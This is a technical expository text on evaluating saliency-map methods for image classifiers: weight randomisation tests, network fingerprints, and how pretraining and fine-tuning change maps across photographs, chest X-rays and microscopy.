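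A change in a map after randomisation counts as an effect of training only if it is clearly larger than the change between equally accurate trained networks, measured with the same metric on the same photographs. The same comparison works for single properties of a map. If the highest scores consistently fall on the dog in maps from trained networks but not in maps from untrained ones, training has produced that focus, however much the fine detail varies. If they fall there equally often in both, the focus is not evidence of training.

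Woerl and colleagues also trained a group of ResNet18 networks from the same random weights, varying only later random choices such as the order of the images. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, which raises the expected similarity from about 0.3 to 0.4. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights also share a starting point, and a much more developed one. Their maps may agree because of what they learned in fine-tuning or because of what they inherited, so these networks are a poor substitute for independently trained ones.

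Woerl and colleagues point out that equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, so variation between networks is not necessarily error. After looking through many maps in sequence, they had the impression that part of the variation came from networks focusing on different features of the class and part from background noise. They were interested in the data rather than in any one network. For example, they wanted to know which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop, and differences between networks are a nuisance for that purpose.

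Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so 30 networks improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5. The averaged map shows what networks trained this way tend to learn from the images. It is much less useful for finding out what a single pretrained network uses, because averaging removes what is particular to each network along with the noise.

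### Maps that identify their network

For a given photograph and a fixed set of weights, most of these methods give the same map every time. The differences between networks are therefore usually not random variation between runs, even though they look like noise to a person. *Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* describes a test of how much information these differences contain. The researchers computed saliency maps from several networks and trained another network to identify which one produced a given map, using only the map. This worked for several saliency methods and for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets. Some methods shared a fingerprint, while others had their own.

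A classifier can tell which of two networks produced a map from differences too small for a person to see. Suppose the two networks' maps differ on average by 5% of a standard deviation at each pixel, upwards at some pixels and downwards at others, which nobody would notice in a heatmap. A classifier that has learned this pattern can flip the signs so that the differences all point the same way, then add up the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 map. The differences total 0.05 × 50,176, or about 2,509 standard deviations of a single pixel. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its total has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{50{,}176} = 224$ in the same units, so the two networks are 11 standard deviations apart and the classifier is almost never wrong. If instead the noise and the difference each stay constant across blocks of 100 pixels, the gap shrinks to 1.1 standard deviations,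 and the classifier still picks the right network about 71% of the time.

Such a pattern may have nothing to do with objects or training. For example, the gradient of an untrained linear classifier equals its weights, so its map is the same random speckle for every photograph, and a single map is enough to identify it. In *Logits are predictive of network type*, Borji (2022) found that a classifier given only the class scores of deep networks could identify the network that produced them with accuracy well above chance. This worked with pretrained and fine-tuned networks, but best with networks whose weights were random. The evidence is indirect because Borji studied outputs rather than saliency maps, but it confirms that a network can be easy to identify before it has learned anything.

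A saliency map can therefore pass the weight randomisation test just by containing a fingerprint, a pattern specific to the network's exact weights. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so the maps differ and the similarity score falls. A learned feature is a pattern in the photograph, such as an ear or a wheel, that the network responds to because of its training. To show one, the maps must consistently give high scores to that pattern across many photographs. A faint fingerprint spread over thousands of pixels doesn't do this, even though it depends entirely on the weights.

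The second network would be more useful if it classified maps as coming from trained or untrained networks, rather than identifying the specific network behind each map. The researchers would test it on maps from networks not represented in its training data. It could not rely on features unique to individual networks, so success would mean that training a network leaves a common mark on its maps. That mark might still be invisible to a person, or lie in the map's texture rather than its focus. Blurring the maps before the test would help separate these possibilities, because a blurred map keeps the location of its high scores but loses most of the fine detail.

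## Random, pretrained and fine-tuned networks on images with two objects

Saliency maps for a trained and an untrained network can highlight the same object for different reasons, and an image with only one object can't be used to tell those reasons apart. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticise the weight randomisation test on this basis. In MNIST images, the digit is the only object, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit. Similar maps for the two networks may therefore both be correct, in which case their similarity isn't evidence against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where the typical photograph has one centred object that matches the label. They address it by adding a second object that the trained network should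 ignore.

### The causal argument

Yona and Greenfeld state the problem as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram has four parts: the task, the image, the network and the map. The task affects the image, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. It also affects the network, because training fits the network to the task. The image and the network both affect the map. This connects the network to the map in two ways, directly and by a detour through the task and the image. To remove the detour, Yona and Greenfeld compare the trained and random networks separately for each task and then average the differences:

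$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x, f_t) - E(x, f_{\text{random}})\big)\; P(t\mid x)$$

Here $E(x,f)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $f$, $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from task $t$. The original test uses one natural task, such as naming the digit.

The general point is sound, but the formula is flawed because differences with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose an image contains a digit and a shape, and a random network's map gives each of them half of the total score. The maps of networks trained to name digits and shapes give the whole score to the digit and the shape, respectively. Their differences from the random map are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If the two tasks are equally likely, the average difference is (0, 0), although both trained maps differ strongly from the random one. Averaging the sizes of the differences would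 avoid this.

The indirect path through the image is also less of a problem than the diagram suggests, because a randomisation test gives both networks the same image, and holding the image fixed blocks that path. The task still matters because it determines what the trained network has learned, and therefore how far a correct map can differ from a random network's map.

### Half digits, added shapes and paired pictures

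Yona and Greenfeld deleted the lower half of each MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones, which it did with perfect accuracy. On whole digits, the guided backpropagation maps for this network clearly differed from those for an untrained one. For an ordinary digit classifier, the corresponding difference is close to zero. If both tasks are equally common, a whole digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the half-digit task with probability 1/3, because only half the digits in the half-digit task are whole. The clear difference therefore gets a third of the weight in the formula, and the average is no longer close to zero.

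Another experiment trained two networks on the same images, each of which showed an MNIST digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or no added shape. One network was trained to classify the digit and the other to classify the shape, and both reached an accuracy of 0.99. In the published examples, the digit network's maps highlight the digit and the shape network's maps highlight the shape, with both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. Both sets of maps look different from the untrained network's. Because the two trained networks were given the same images, the images cannot explain why their maps differ. However, it is unclear what a correct map for the shape network would look like when no shape is present, because the correct answer then depends on something missing from the image.

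The experiment most relevant to pretraining used pairs of pictures from TinyImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Yona and Greenfeld chose five classes to set the label (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream and gondola) and five to serve as distractors (wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone and baboon). Each pair combined one picture from each group in random positions, so the correct label for an espresso and a baboon was always "espresso". They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs until its test accuracy was about 0.77, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

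They then compared the fine-tuned network with the same pretrained network before fine-tuning and with a random ResNet-18. In the examples, the random and pretrained networks' maps had positive scores on both pictures, while the fine-tuned network's maps had them only on the picture that set the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both gave this result.

### What the pretrained network adds to the comparison

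The comparison with the pretrained network suggests that the selective focus came from training on the pairs rather than from ImageNet training. The random and fine-tuned networks alone could not distinguish between these explanations. A simple preference for the centre or for one side is also ruled out, because the pictures were placed at random and neither preference would consistently pick out the right one.

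All ten classes come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already learned to recognise both kinds of picture. The change in the maps therefore does not mean that fine-tuning taught the network to recognise espresso. Before fine-tuning, the network had not learned that baboons and woks are irrelevant to the new task. A map that covers both pictures can come from a network that recognises neither object or from one that recognises both.

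Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example images. They report no similarity scores and do not measure what share of each map falls on the relevant picture, so the examples don't show how often the fine-tuned network's maps were selective. They tested two saliency methods on small MNIST networks and on ResNet-18. They also assume that only one object matters. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* points out that in medical imaging or autonomous driving, an accurate prediction may depend on how several regions interact.

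Yona and Greenfeld also computed the maps for the true label without specifying which output layer they used before fine-tuning, so it is unclear which class score the pretrained network's map explains. If they kept the original 1,000-class layer, the map explained a score that ImageNet training had already tied to espresso, and the method still highlighted the baboon. If they attached a new five-class layer, its weights were still random, and the map explained a meaningless score computed from learned features. The pretrained network would then lack selective focus for the same reason as a network whose top layer has just been randomised. Computing maps for both "espresso" and "baboon" with the original output layer would have shown whether the pretrained network's maps focus on the object that matches the chosen class.

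### A second verdict on guided backpropagation

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation passes their revised test as well as the gradient does, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. They add that the test may be too weak to separate methods. A method passes if its maps change with training on at least one task. Passing doesn't help someone whose own network gives the same guided map before and after randomisation, as in the X-ray example.

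The result is compatible with the earlier finding that guided backpropagation does not depend on the later layers. The convolutional layers determine which parts of the image the method removes, and fine-tuning can change those layers. If the new task does not require recognizing baboons, the convolutional layers can learn to stop responding to them. An untrained network filters out neither picture, and the theorem of Zheng and colleagues implies that the guided map will approximately reproduce both. If one froze the convolutional layers and trained only the output layer, guided backpropagation should still highlight both pictures.

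Guided backpropagation did worse in a larger experiment. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes to make 100,000 images. They fine-tuned one ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, about chance, but left the scene network's at 95.5%, so the object clearly mattered to only one of them. For each method, they took the average score it gave the object in the object network and subtracted the average in the scene network. Across 10,000 images, Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the saliency methods, while guided backpropagation gave the object similar scores in both networks.

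They also trained scene classifiers on images where a pasted dog appeared in one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in all ten classes, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The dog's score in Grad-CAM maps fell as the dog became less informative, but its edges stayed visible in the guided backpropagation maps throughout.

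These averages are better evidence than a few examples, but the two studies also used different tasks. Yona and Greenfeld's network could ignore a whole picture, while the scene network had to ignore a dog in the middle of the scene it was classifying. Yang and Kim included neither an untrained network nor the pretrained network that both of theirs started from, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

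### Scoring maps on grids of photographs

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, provide both a score and an untrained control. They arrange four photographs in a 2 × 2 mosaic, two from the class they want explained and two from other classes. The Focus score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the two target photographs:

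$$\text{Focus} = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of positive values on the target photographs, and $R_3$ and $R_4$ are the sums on the other photographs. A map that does not depend on the class should score about 0.5.

Arias-Duart and colleagues pretrained a VGG-16 on ImageNet and then trained it on cats and dogs. On 2,812 mosaics of cats and dogs, Grad-CAM had a mean Focus of 0.94 with this network and 0.49 with a completely random VGG-16. The random network's maps may still have followed the animals, because every quarter of a mosaic contains one, and a map that followed all four equally would score 0.5. Merely following objects therefore gives a map no advantage on a mosaic, unlike on a single-object photograph.

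Resetting only the top layer lowered Grad-CAM's mean Focus to 0.5 on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception v3, even though the layers below kept their trained weights. A score near 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a network lacks learned features. Neither image position nor general activity on objects can produce a score well above 0.5, so such a score is good evidence that the network has learned to connect the class with something in photographs of that class.

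Arias-Duart and colleagues also tested networks that had been through ImageNet training only, on 10,000 mosaics of ImageNet classes.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

ImageNet training can thus produce selective focus without fine-tuning, if the chosen class is an ImageNet class and the method is class-specific. The pretrained ResNet-18 may have highlighted both pictures in Yona and Greenfeld's examples partly because of the two methods they chose. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, is barely selective here either.

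A correct map can also have a low Focus. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, the ResNet-18 map for "peacock" had some high values on an iguana's head, around a circular scale that resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for another mosaic of the same classes in which the scale was hardly visible. If the network responded to the scale as if it were an eyespot, those high values were correct. Focus also leaves out negative values. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adds measures that count negative values on photographs of the other classes as correct.

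### Selective information that the map hides

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 × 2 grids of photographs from four different classes, where a uniform map puts 25% of its positive values on the correct photograph. The networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, were trained only on ImageNet. At the level of pixels, positive values from the gradient-based methods were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Blurring the maps made both gradient times input and integrated gradients much more selective on VGG11, and with the widest blur integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM applied at the last layer. In one grid that included photographs of a dog and a wolf, gradient times input marked the area around both animals, but after blurring only the dog had positive values.

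The pixel-level maps of the pretrained VGG11 therefore contained information about the class, but noise hid it. Yona and Greenfeld's gradient maps may have contained some as well, and a score computed after blurring could have revealed it. On ResNet-18, however, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, because VGG11 with batch normalisation layers behaved the same way.

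They also built a stricter test in which only one photograph in the grid could influence each class score. Gradient-based methods did almost perfectly, because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection. An untrained network with the same connections would give the same zeros, so success on this test is evidence that a method reflects the architecture, but not that the network has learned anything.

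Selective focus can also depend on the output layer alone. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained networks and trained only a new classifier on top. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends only on the differences between class scores. If two classes score 3 and 1, adding 10 to both leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Most of the first class's score of 13 then comes from something it shares with the second, so a map that divides up the score will mainly show what they share. Gairola and colleagues constructed two output layers that always give identical predictions. LRP put 65.7% of its positive values on the correct photograph in the grid with one layer, but only 11.9% with the other.

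Binary cross-entropy, which is computed separately for each class score, penalises such shared additions. Switching to this loss raised the LRP result from 52% to 92% on a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. The learned features below the output layer were the same in both cases, so a pretrained network's map can spread over several objects even when its features distinguish them well.

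Similar comparisons can be made with object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one image. *ODAM* (2023) shows heatmaps for "person" from a trained and an untrained detector. With random weights, both the predictions and the heatmaps were wrong. Because the two detectors made different predictions, it is hard to tell how much of the change in the heatmaps came from the weights and how much from explaining a different prediction.

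### From photographs to text

A method's result on a sanity check can also depend on the type of network and data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, applied integrated gradients to Inception on photographs and to BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. They applied cascading randomisation to both networks and computed the maps with and without the factor $x - x'$, the difference between the input and the baseline.

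On photographs, the standard maps kept the structure of the image, while the maps without the factor looked random from the third randomised layer on. The SSIM between the maps without the factor and the original map was about half that of the standard maps. On text, both versions looked arbitrary once the first layer was randomised, and their median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero.

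The difference has a plausible explanation. BERT represents each word or part of a word by a long list of numbers $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues add up the scores of all the numbers to get one score per word. If the gradients $g_d$ are random, independent and have standard deviation $s$, and the baseline is zero, then

$$\sum_d e_d\, g_d \quad\text{has standard deviation}\quad s\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_d e_d^2}$$

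The vector that represents a word affects the typical size of the word's score only through its norm. If the norms are similar across words, no word stands out merely because of its input. But pixel values in a photograph range from zero to the maximum, so some areas stand out whatever the gradients are.

The contrast between images and text is probably smaller than these results suggest. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, which may account for part of the difference. They also computed rank correlations for both, and these were close to zero after randomisation, with and without the factor. They advise computing maps both with and without the factor to show how much of the visible structure comes from the input.

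## What pretraining and fine-tuning change in the maps

In Yona and Greenfeld's picture pairs, fine-tuning seemed to move a network's maps onto the relevant picture, but they showed only examples. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, measured how well maps from many networks match regions that people have marked. Their main finding is that larger networks mostly do not give better maps, but they also compared networks with and without pretraining.

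The experiment used eleven networks, all trained to answer a yes-or-no question about each image. Seven started from random weights: four ResNets with 18 to 101 layers and three DenseNets with 121 to 201. The other four were pretrained: a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert (a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays), and two vision transformers on a version of ImageNet with more than 14 million images. Only ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 appear both with and without pretraining, so the comparison between pretrained and randomly initialized networks depends on those two pairs.

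The images came from three collections. Oxford-IIIT Pet has 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs with a mask around each animal. COVID-QU-Ex has 4,369 chest X-rays on which clinicians marked infected areas. The third has 12,047 chest X-rays, some of which show a pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall.

Cedro and Chlebus fine-tuned the pretrained networks in two stages. They first froze the pretrained layers and trained only a new output layer. They then unfroze those layers and continued training with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the initial rate for the networks trained from scratch. They repeated every run with three random seeds and computed maps for 200 test images per seed.

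The five map methods were the gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and feature permutation. GradientSHAP resembles integrated gradients but uses randomly chosen baselines and adds noise to the image. Feature permutation swaps a patch of 16 × 16 pixels with the patch at the same position in other images and records how much the network's performance changes.

### What a random map would score

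The main localisation score was Relevance Rank Accuracy. If the mask $G$ contains $K$ pixels, one takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels of the map, $P_K$, and computes the share that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{RRA} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K}$$

A perfect match scores 1. A map of random numbers has an expected score equal to the mask's share of the image, because each of its top pixels lands in the mask with probability $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of pixels in the image. The average share is 0.297 for Pet, 0.181 for COVID-QU-Ex and 0.014 for pneumothorax, so a score of 0.3 is close to chance on the pet photographs but far above chance on the pneumothorax X-rays.

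The table gives the scores for ResNet-50 trained from scratch and for the ImageNet-pretrained version after fine-tuning.

| Map | Pet: scratch | Pet: pretrained | COVID: scratch | COVID: pretrained | Pneumothorax: scratch | Pneumothorax: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (expected) | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.367 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
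| Integrated gradients | 0.339 | 0.358 | 0.214 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.336 | 0.356 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.373 | 0.458 | 0.229 | 0.266 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Feature permutation | 0.328 | 0.372 | 0.279 | 0.292 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

On Pet, pretraining roughly doubled the margin above chance for both Grad-CAM (from 0.076 to 0.161) and the gradient (from 0.034 to 0.070). The margins are small, but a faithful map need not score near 1. Suppose a network recognises pets by their heads alone and the head makes up a fifth of the animal. A map that marks exactly the head fills a fifth of the $K$ places correctly. If random pixels fill the rest, about a quarter of those also land on the animal, and the score is only 0.40.

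Beating chance is also easy, because pets tend to be near the middle of the photograph. A map that always marks the centre should beat random numbers, but Cedro and Chlebus did not include one as a baseline. Coarse maps benefit most from this central placement. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) points out that, for networks whose last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells, a strong score on the pointing game, which checks only whether a map's peak falls on the object, may mean little more than a blurry blob on a large central object.

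Their second score, Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the share of positive values that fall inside the mask and the share of negative values that fall outside it. Nearly all the gradient-based maps scored about 0.5, the same as a random signed map. But a map with all its values on the animal, both positive and negative, would also score 0.5, because the first share would be 1 and the second 0. Since the sign of a gradient may reflect only the object's contrast with its background, a score of 0.5 is weak evidence that these maps missed the animal. For Grad-CAM, which has only positive values, Cedro and Chlebus give the baseline as 0. It should be half the mask's share of the image, or about 0.15 on Pet, so Grad-CAM's scores there of 0.181 from scratch and 0.225 with pretraining are closer to the baseline than they appear.

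### An even split that hides two different results

Cedro and Chlebus made 60 comparisons between pretraining and training from scratch, using two pairs of networks, three image collections, five methods and two scores. Fifteen favoured pretraining and fifteen favoured training from scratch, counting one tie, and the other 30 showed no significant difference. They conclude that pretraining does not consistently improve localisation.

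The even split comes from pooling two different kinds of pretraining. For the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, eight comparisons favoured pretraining, three favoured training from scratch, one was the tie, and 18 were not significant. For the CheXpert-pretrained DenseNet-121, seven favoured pretraining and eleven favoured training from scratch. But 14 of those 18 significant results come from Pet and COVID-QU-Ex, and the network did not converge on either dataset within 100 epochs with any seed, so those 14 are weak evidence about pretraining in general.

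ImageNet pretraining therefore tended to improve localisation, mostly by a small amount. For Grad-CAM on Pet, Cliff's delta is 0.20, which means a randomly chosen map from the pretrained network localises the pet better than one from the other network about 60% of the time. ImageNet also contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so the pretrained network had learned a lot about pets before it saw this task. That earlier learning may explain its better maps more than fine-tuning does.

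On the COVID X-rays, pretraining raised the Grad-CAM score and lowered the gradient score, although both networks classified almost perfectly. The CheXpert network that had failed to converge had the highest Grad-CAM score of all eleven networks on that collection, 0.349.

For pneumothorax, a network can classify X-rays well even when its saliency maps don't locate the disease. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC (the probability that the network ranks a random positive X-ray above a random negative one) from 0.77 to 0.87, but its maps stayed near chance. Pretraining DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, which also consists of chest X-rays, left its AUC at 0.86 but lowered the gradient's localisation score from 0.033 to 0.014, the chance level.

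Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks rely on cues outside the marked regions. That is plausible, but the masks are also very small, averaging 709 pixels, while one cell of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map covers 1,024. Cells that large are hard to match to a thin crescent of air at the edge of the lung, even if the network uses it.

### Why the pretrained network's maps changed more under randomisation

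Cedro and Chlebus also ran a version of the weight randomisation test on the Pet photographs. They gave new random weights to ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change in each map as one minus the absolute correlation between the old map and the new one. ResNet-50's maps changed more with pretraining than without it for every method.

| Map | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
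|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.848 | 0.998 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.713 | 0.994 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.801 | 0.996 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.904 |
| Feature permutation | 0.857 | 0.986 |

They read this as stronger dependence on what the network has learned. Noise could produce the same numbers, and it is a serious alternative explanation for the gradient maps. Gradients are known to get noisier with depth, and among the networks trained from scratch, the change in gradient maps rose with depth, from 0.788 for ResNet-18 to 0.848 for ResNet-50 and 0.890 for ResNet-101. If depth alone can raise the figure, a further rise to 0.998 need not come from learned content.

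Noise of this kind probably didn't cause Grad-CAM's jump to 0.904, because its maps are smooth and the change fell slightly with depth, from 0.619 to 0.575. The maps of the network trained from scratch may consist largely of a pattern that remains after randomisation, such as a general emphasis on the centre, while those of the pretrained network may follow the individual animal more closely. The pretrained network's better localisation score fits this explanation.

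A difference in scale cannot directly explain the result, because multiplying a map by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged. It could explain another of their findings, that shuffling the pixels of the photographs changed the gradient maps more for the pretrained network than for the one trained from scratch. The distance between the old and new maps was 0.082 for the pretrained network and 0.003 for the other. This distance is proportional to the values in the maps, so gradients 27 times as large would produce the same gap even if both networks responded to the shuffling in the same way.

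In the randomisation test, new weights that are much larger or smaller than the pretrained ones might still disrupt the signal in the remaining layers, whatever the old weights had encoded. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would be a better control because it destroys the learned patterns but keeps the sizes. Comparing maps across Cedro and Chlebus's three seeds would also have given a baseline for these changes in the maps.

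### Fine-tuned networks against random ones on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, made several of the comparisons missing from the newer study. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. They then compared eight kinds of map with regions experts had marked.

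Their localisation score uses each pixel's value to predict whether the pixel belongs to the marked region. The score is the area under the curve of precision (the share of selected pixels that are correct) against recall (the share of the region that has been found). As a baseline, they averaged all the marked regions in the training and validation images and used this average as the map for every test image. The baseline map shows where the disease usually appears but contains no information about the individual patient.

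The average picture scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients within segments of the image, was the only method to score significantly higher on either task, with 0.224 and 0.519. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average picture for pneumothorax and scored below it for pneumonia. A map can therefore score far better than random numbers by marking where the disease usually appears, without providing evidence that the network found anything in this particular X-ray. Networks trained specifically to locate the disease scored 0.404 and 0.596.

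Arun and colleagues also computed the localisation scores after randomising all the weights. The gradient, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI localised pneumonia better with the fine-tuned network than with the random one. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally well with either network, and both versions of SmoothGrad did better with random weights. For pneumothorax, every method did better with fine-tuned weights except the two versions of SmoothGrad, which showed no significant difference. So whether good localisation is evidence of training depends on the method and the disease, even for the same architecture.

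They also proposed a threshold for the randomisation test. A method passes if the SSIM between the fine-tuned and random networks' maps of one X-ray is lower than the average SSIM between the fine-tuned network's maps of two different X-rays. Randomising all the weights must therefore change the map more than switching to another patient's X-ray does on average.

| Map | Pneumothorax: random weights | Pneumothorax: other patient | Pneumonia: random weights | Pneumonia: other patient |
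|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| SmoothGrad of integrated gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |

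Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed both times and the gradient failed once, whereas in the 2018 experiments guided backpropagation failed and the gradient passed. For pneumothorax, however, guided backpropagation passed by only 0.004 and the gradient failed by only 0.011, while scores varied between images by at least 0.04. XRAI failed clearly on both tasks, probably because it takes the borders of its segments from the X-ray itself.

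Comparing two separately fine-tuned Inception v3 networks is more informative. For pneumonia, the SSIM between their SmoothGrad maps was 0.270, and randomising one network's weights lowered it only to 0.253. For pneumothorax, randomisation should also have lowered the SSIM but raised it, from 0.176 to 0.565 for SmoothGrad and from 0.643 to 0.814 for XRAI. SSIM depends strongly on contrast, so a difference in contrast could explain the increases. Whatever the cause, these scores can't isolate the effect of training.

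A short companion paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), adds a label randomisation test on the pneumonia X-rays. Grad-CAM's overlap with the marked boxes dropped sharply after Inception v3 was retrained on randomly flipped labels. The gradient, XRAI and SmoothGrad of integrated gradients hardly changed, and they also changed little when the weights were random. If this network too began with ImageNet weights, it would keep many features learned from ImageNet even after training on flipped labels. Maps that stayed the same could then reflect the lungs, the method or the inherited features.

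### A colour preference that survives fine-tuning

Sometimes the part of a map inherited from pretraining is visible. Molnár, Szabó and Horváth (2025) found such a case in networks that outline structures in brain tissue (*Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation*). An electron microscope records the tissue as a stack of greyscale slices. To use a network pretrained on ImageNet, researchers often load three neighbouring slices into its red, green and blue channels and have it segment the middle one. The two outer slices should matter equally, since nothing about the task distinguishes them.

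Molnár and colleagues compared the distributions of saliency values for the two outer slices using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. On SNEMI, a brain tissue dataset with 75 training images, the distance was 30.6 after fine-tuning from ImageNet weights and 9.6 after training from scratch.

They suspected that the imbalance came from colour. The three channels of a photograph carry different information, and ImageNet training gives each its own first-layer weights. To test this, they copied the pretrained green weights into all three channels before fine-tuning. The distance dropped to 0.28, while segmentation quality stayed almost the same. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, was 0.936 with ordinary ImageNet weights, 0.935 with the copied ones, and 0.928 with training from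 scratch.

The formula for the gradient explains why this works. Let $g^k$ be the signal that backpropagation returns to filter $k$ of the first layer. The gradient for a pixel in channel $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij,u}} = \sum_{k,h,w} g^k_{i-h,\,j-w}\;\theta^k_{h,w,u}$$

A slice's channel affects its gradient map only through the weights $\theta$. If all three channels have the same weights, the three slices get identical gradient maps, whatever the slices contain. The distance is therefore zero when fine-tuning starts, and the small final value means that fine-tuning barely separated the channels. With ordinary ImageNet weights, the channels start out unequal, and fine-tuning did not equalize them.

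The comparison with training from scratch is less certain, because a network with larger gradients also has a larger Wasserstein distance. Dividing that distance by the average distance between all pairs of slices removes the effect of scale. On SNEMI, this gives 0.53 for ImageNet weights and 0.82 for training from scratch, which reverses the order. On the other two datasets, the ImageNet networks remain more unbalanced, with 0.81 against 0.17 on one and 0.36 against 0.05 on the other.

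Molnár and colleagues also covered parts of the input and recorded how the output changed. The two outer slices again differed more with ImageNet weights (22.2) than with training from scratch (8.5) or copied weights (9.8), so the imbalance probably affects the network's behaviour as well as its gradients. The maps had shown something the network learned from colour photographs that had no value for the new task. The experiment is unusually convincing because it changed the suspected cause and measured the result, whereas most studies only compare finished networks.

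### Learning from captions before learning the classes

The kind of training a network receives before the final task also affects its maps. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) started with two copies of an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer. They trained the first to name the 200 bird species in CUB-200 and the second to help a language model write descriptions of the same birds. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the species labels. The copies reached similar accuracy, 85.7% for the first and 84.7% for the second.

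The maps came from two methods. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch influences the result, and a variant adds gradients to make the map class-specific. In the class-specific maps, 68.5% of the total value fell on the background for the classification-trained network and 61.4% for the caption-trained one. The caption-trained network's maps also put slightly more emphasis on marked parts such as the beak and wings.

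In a second experiment, on Oxford-IIIT Pet, the background share also fell, from 52.8% to 47.9%, even though the captions described the surroundings as well as the animals. This counts against explaining the bird result by the fact that the bird captions never mention the background. Animals cover about 30% of the Pet photographs, so a uniform map would put around 70% on the background, well above the share for either network. Each bird photograph also came with ten captions but only one species label, so the two copies differed in how much they had to learn from as well as in the kind of training.

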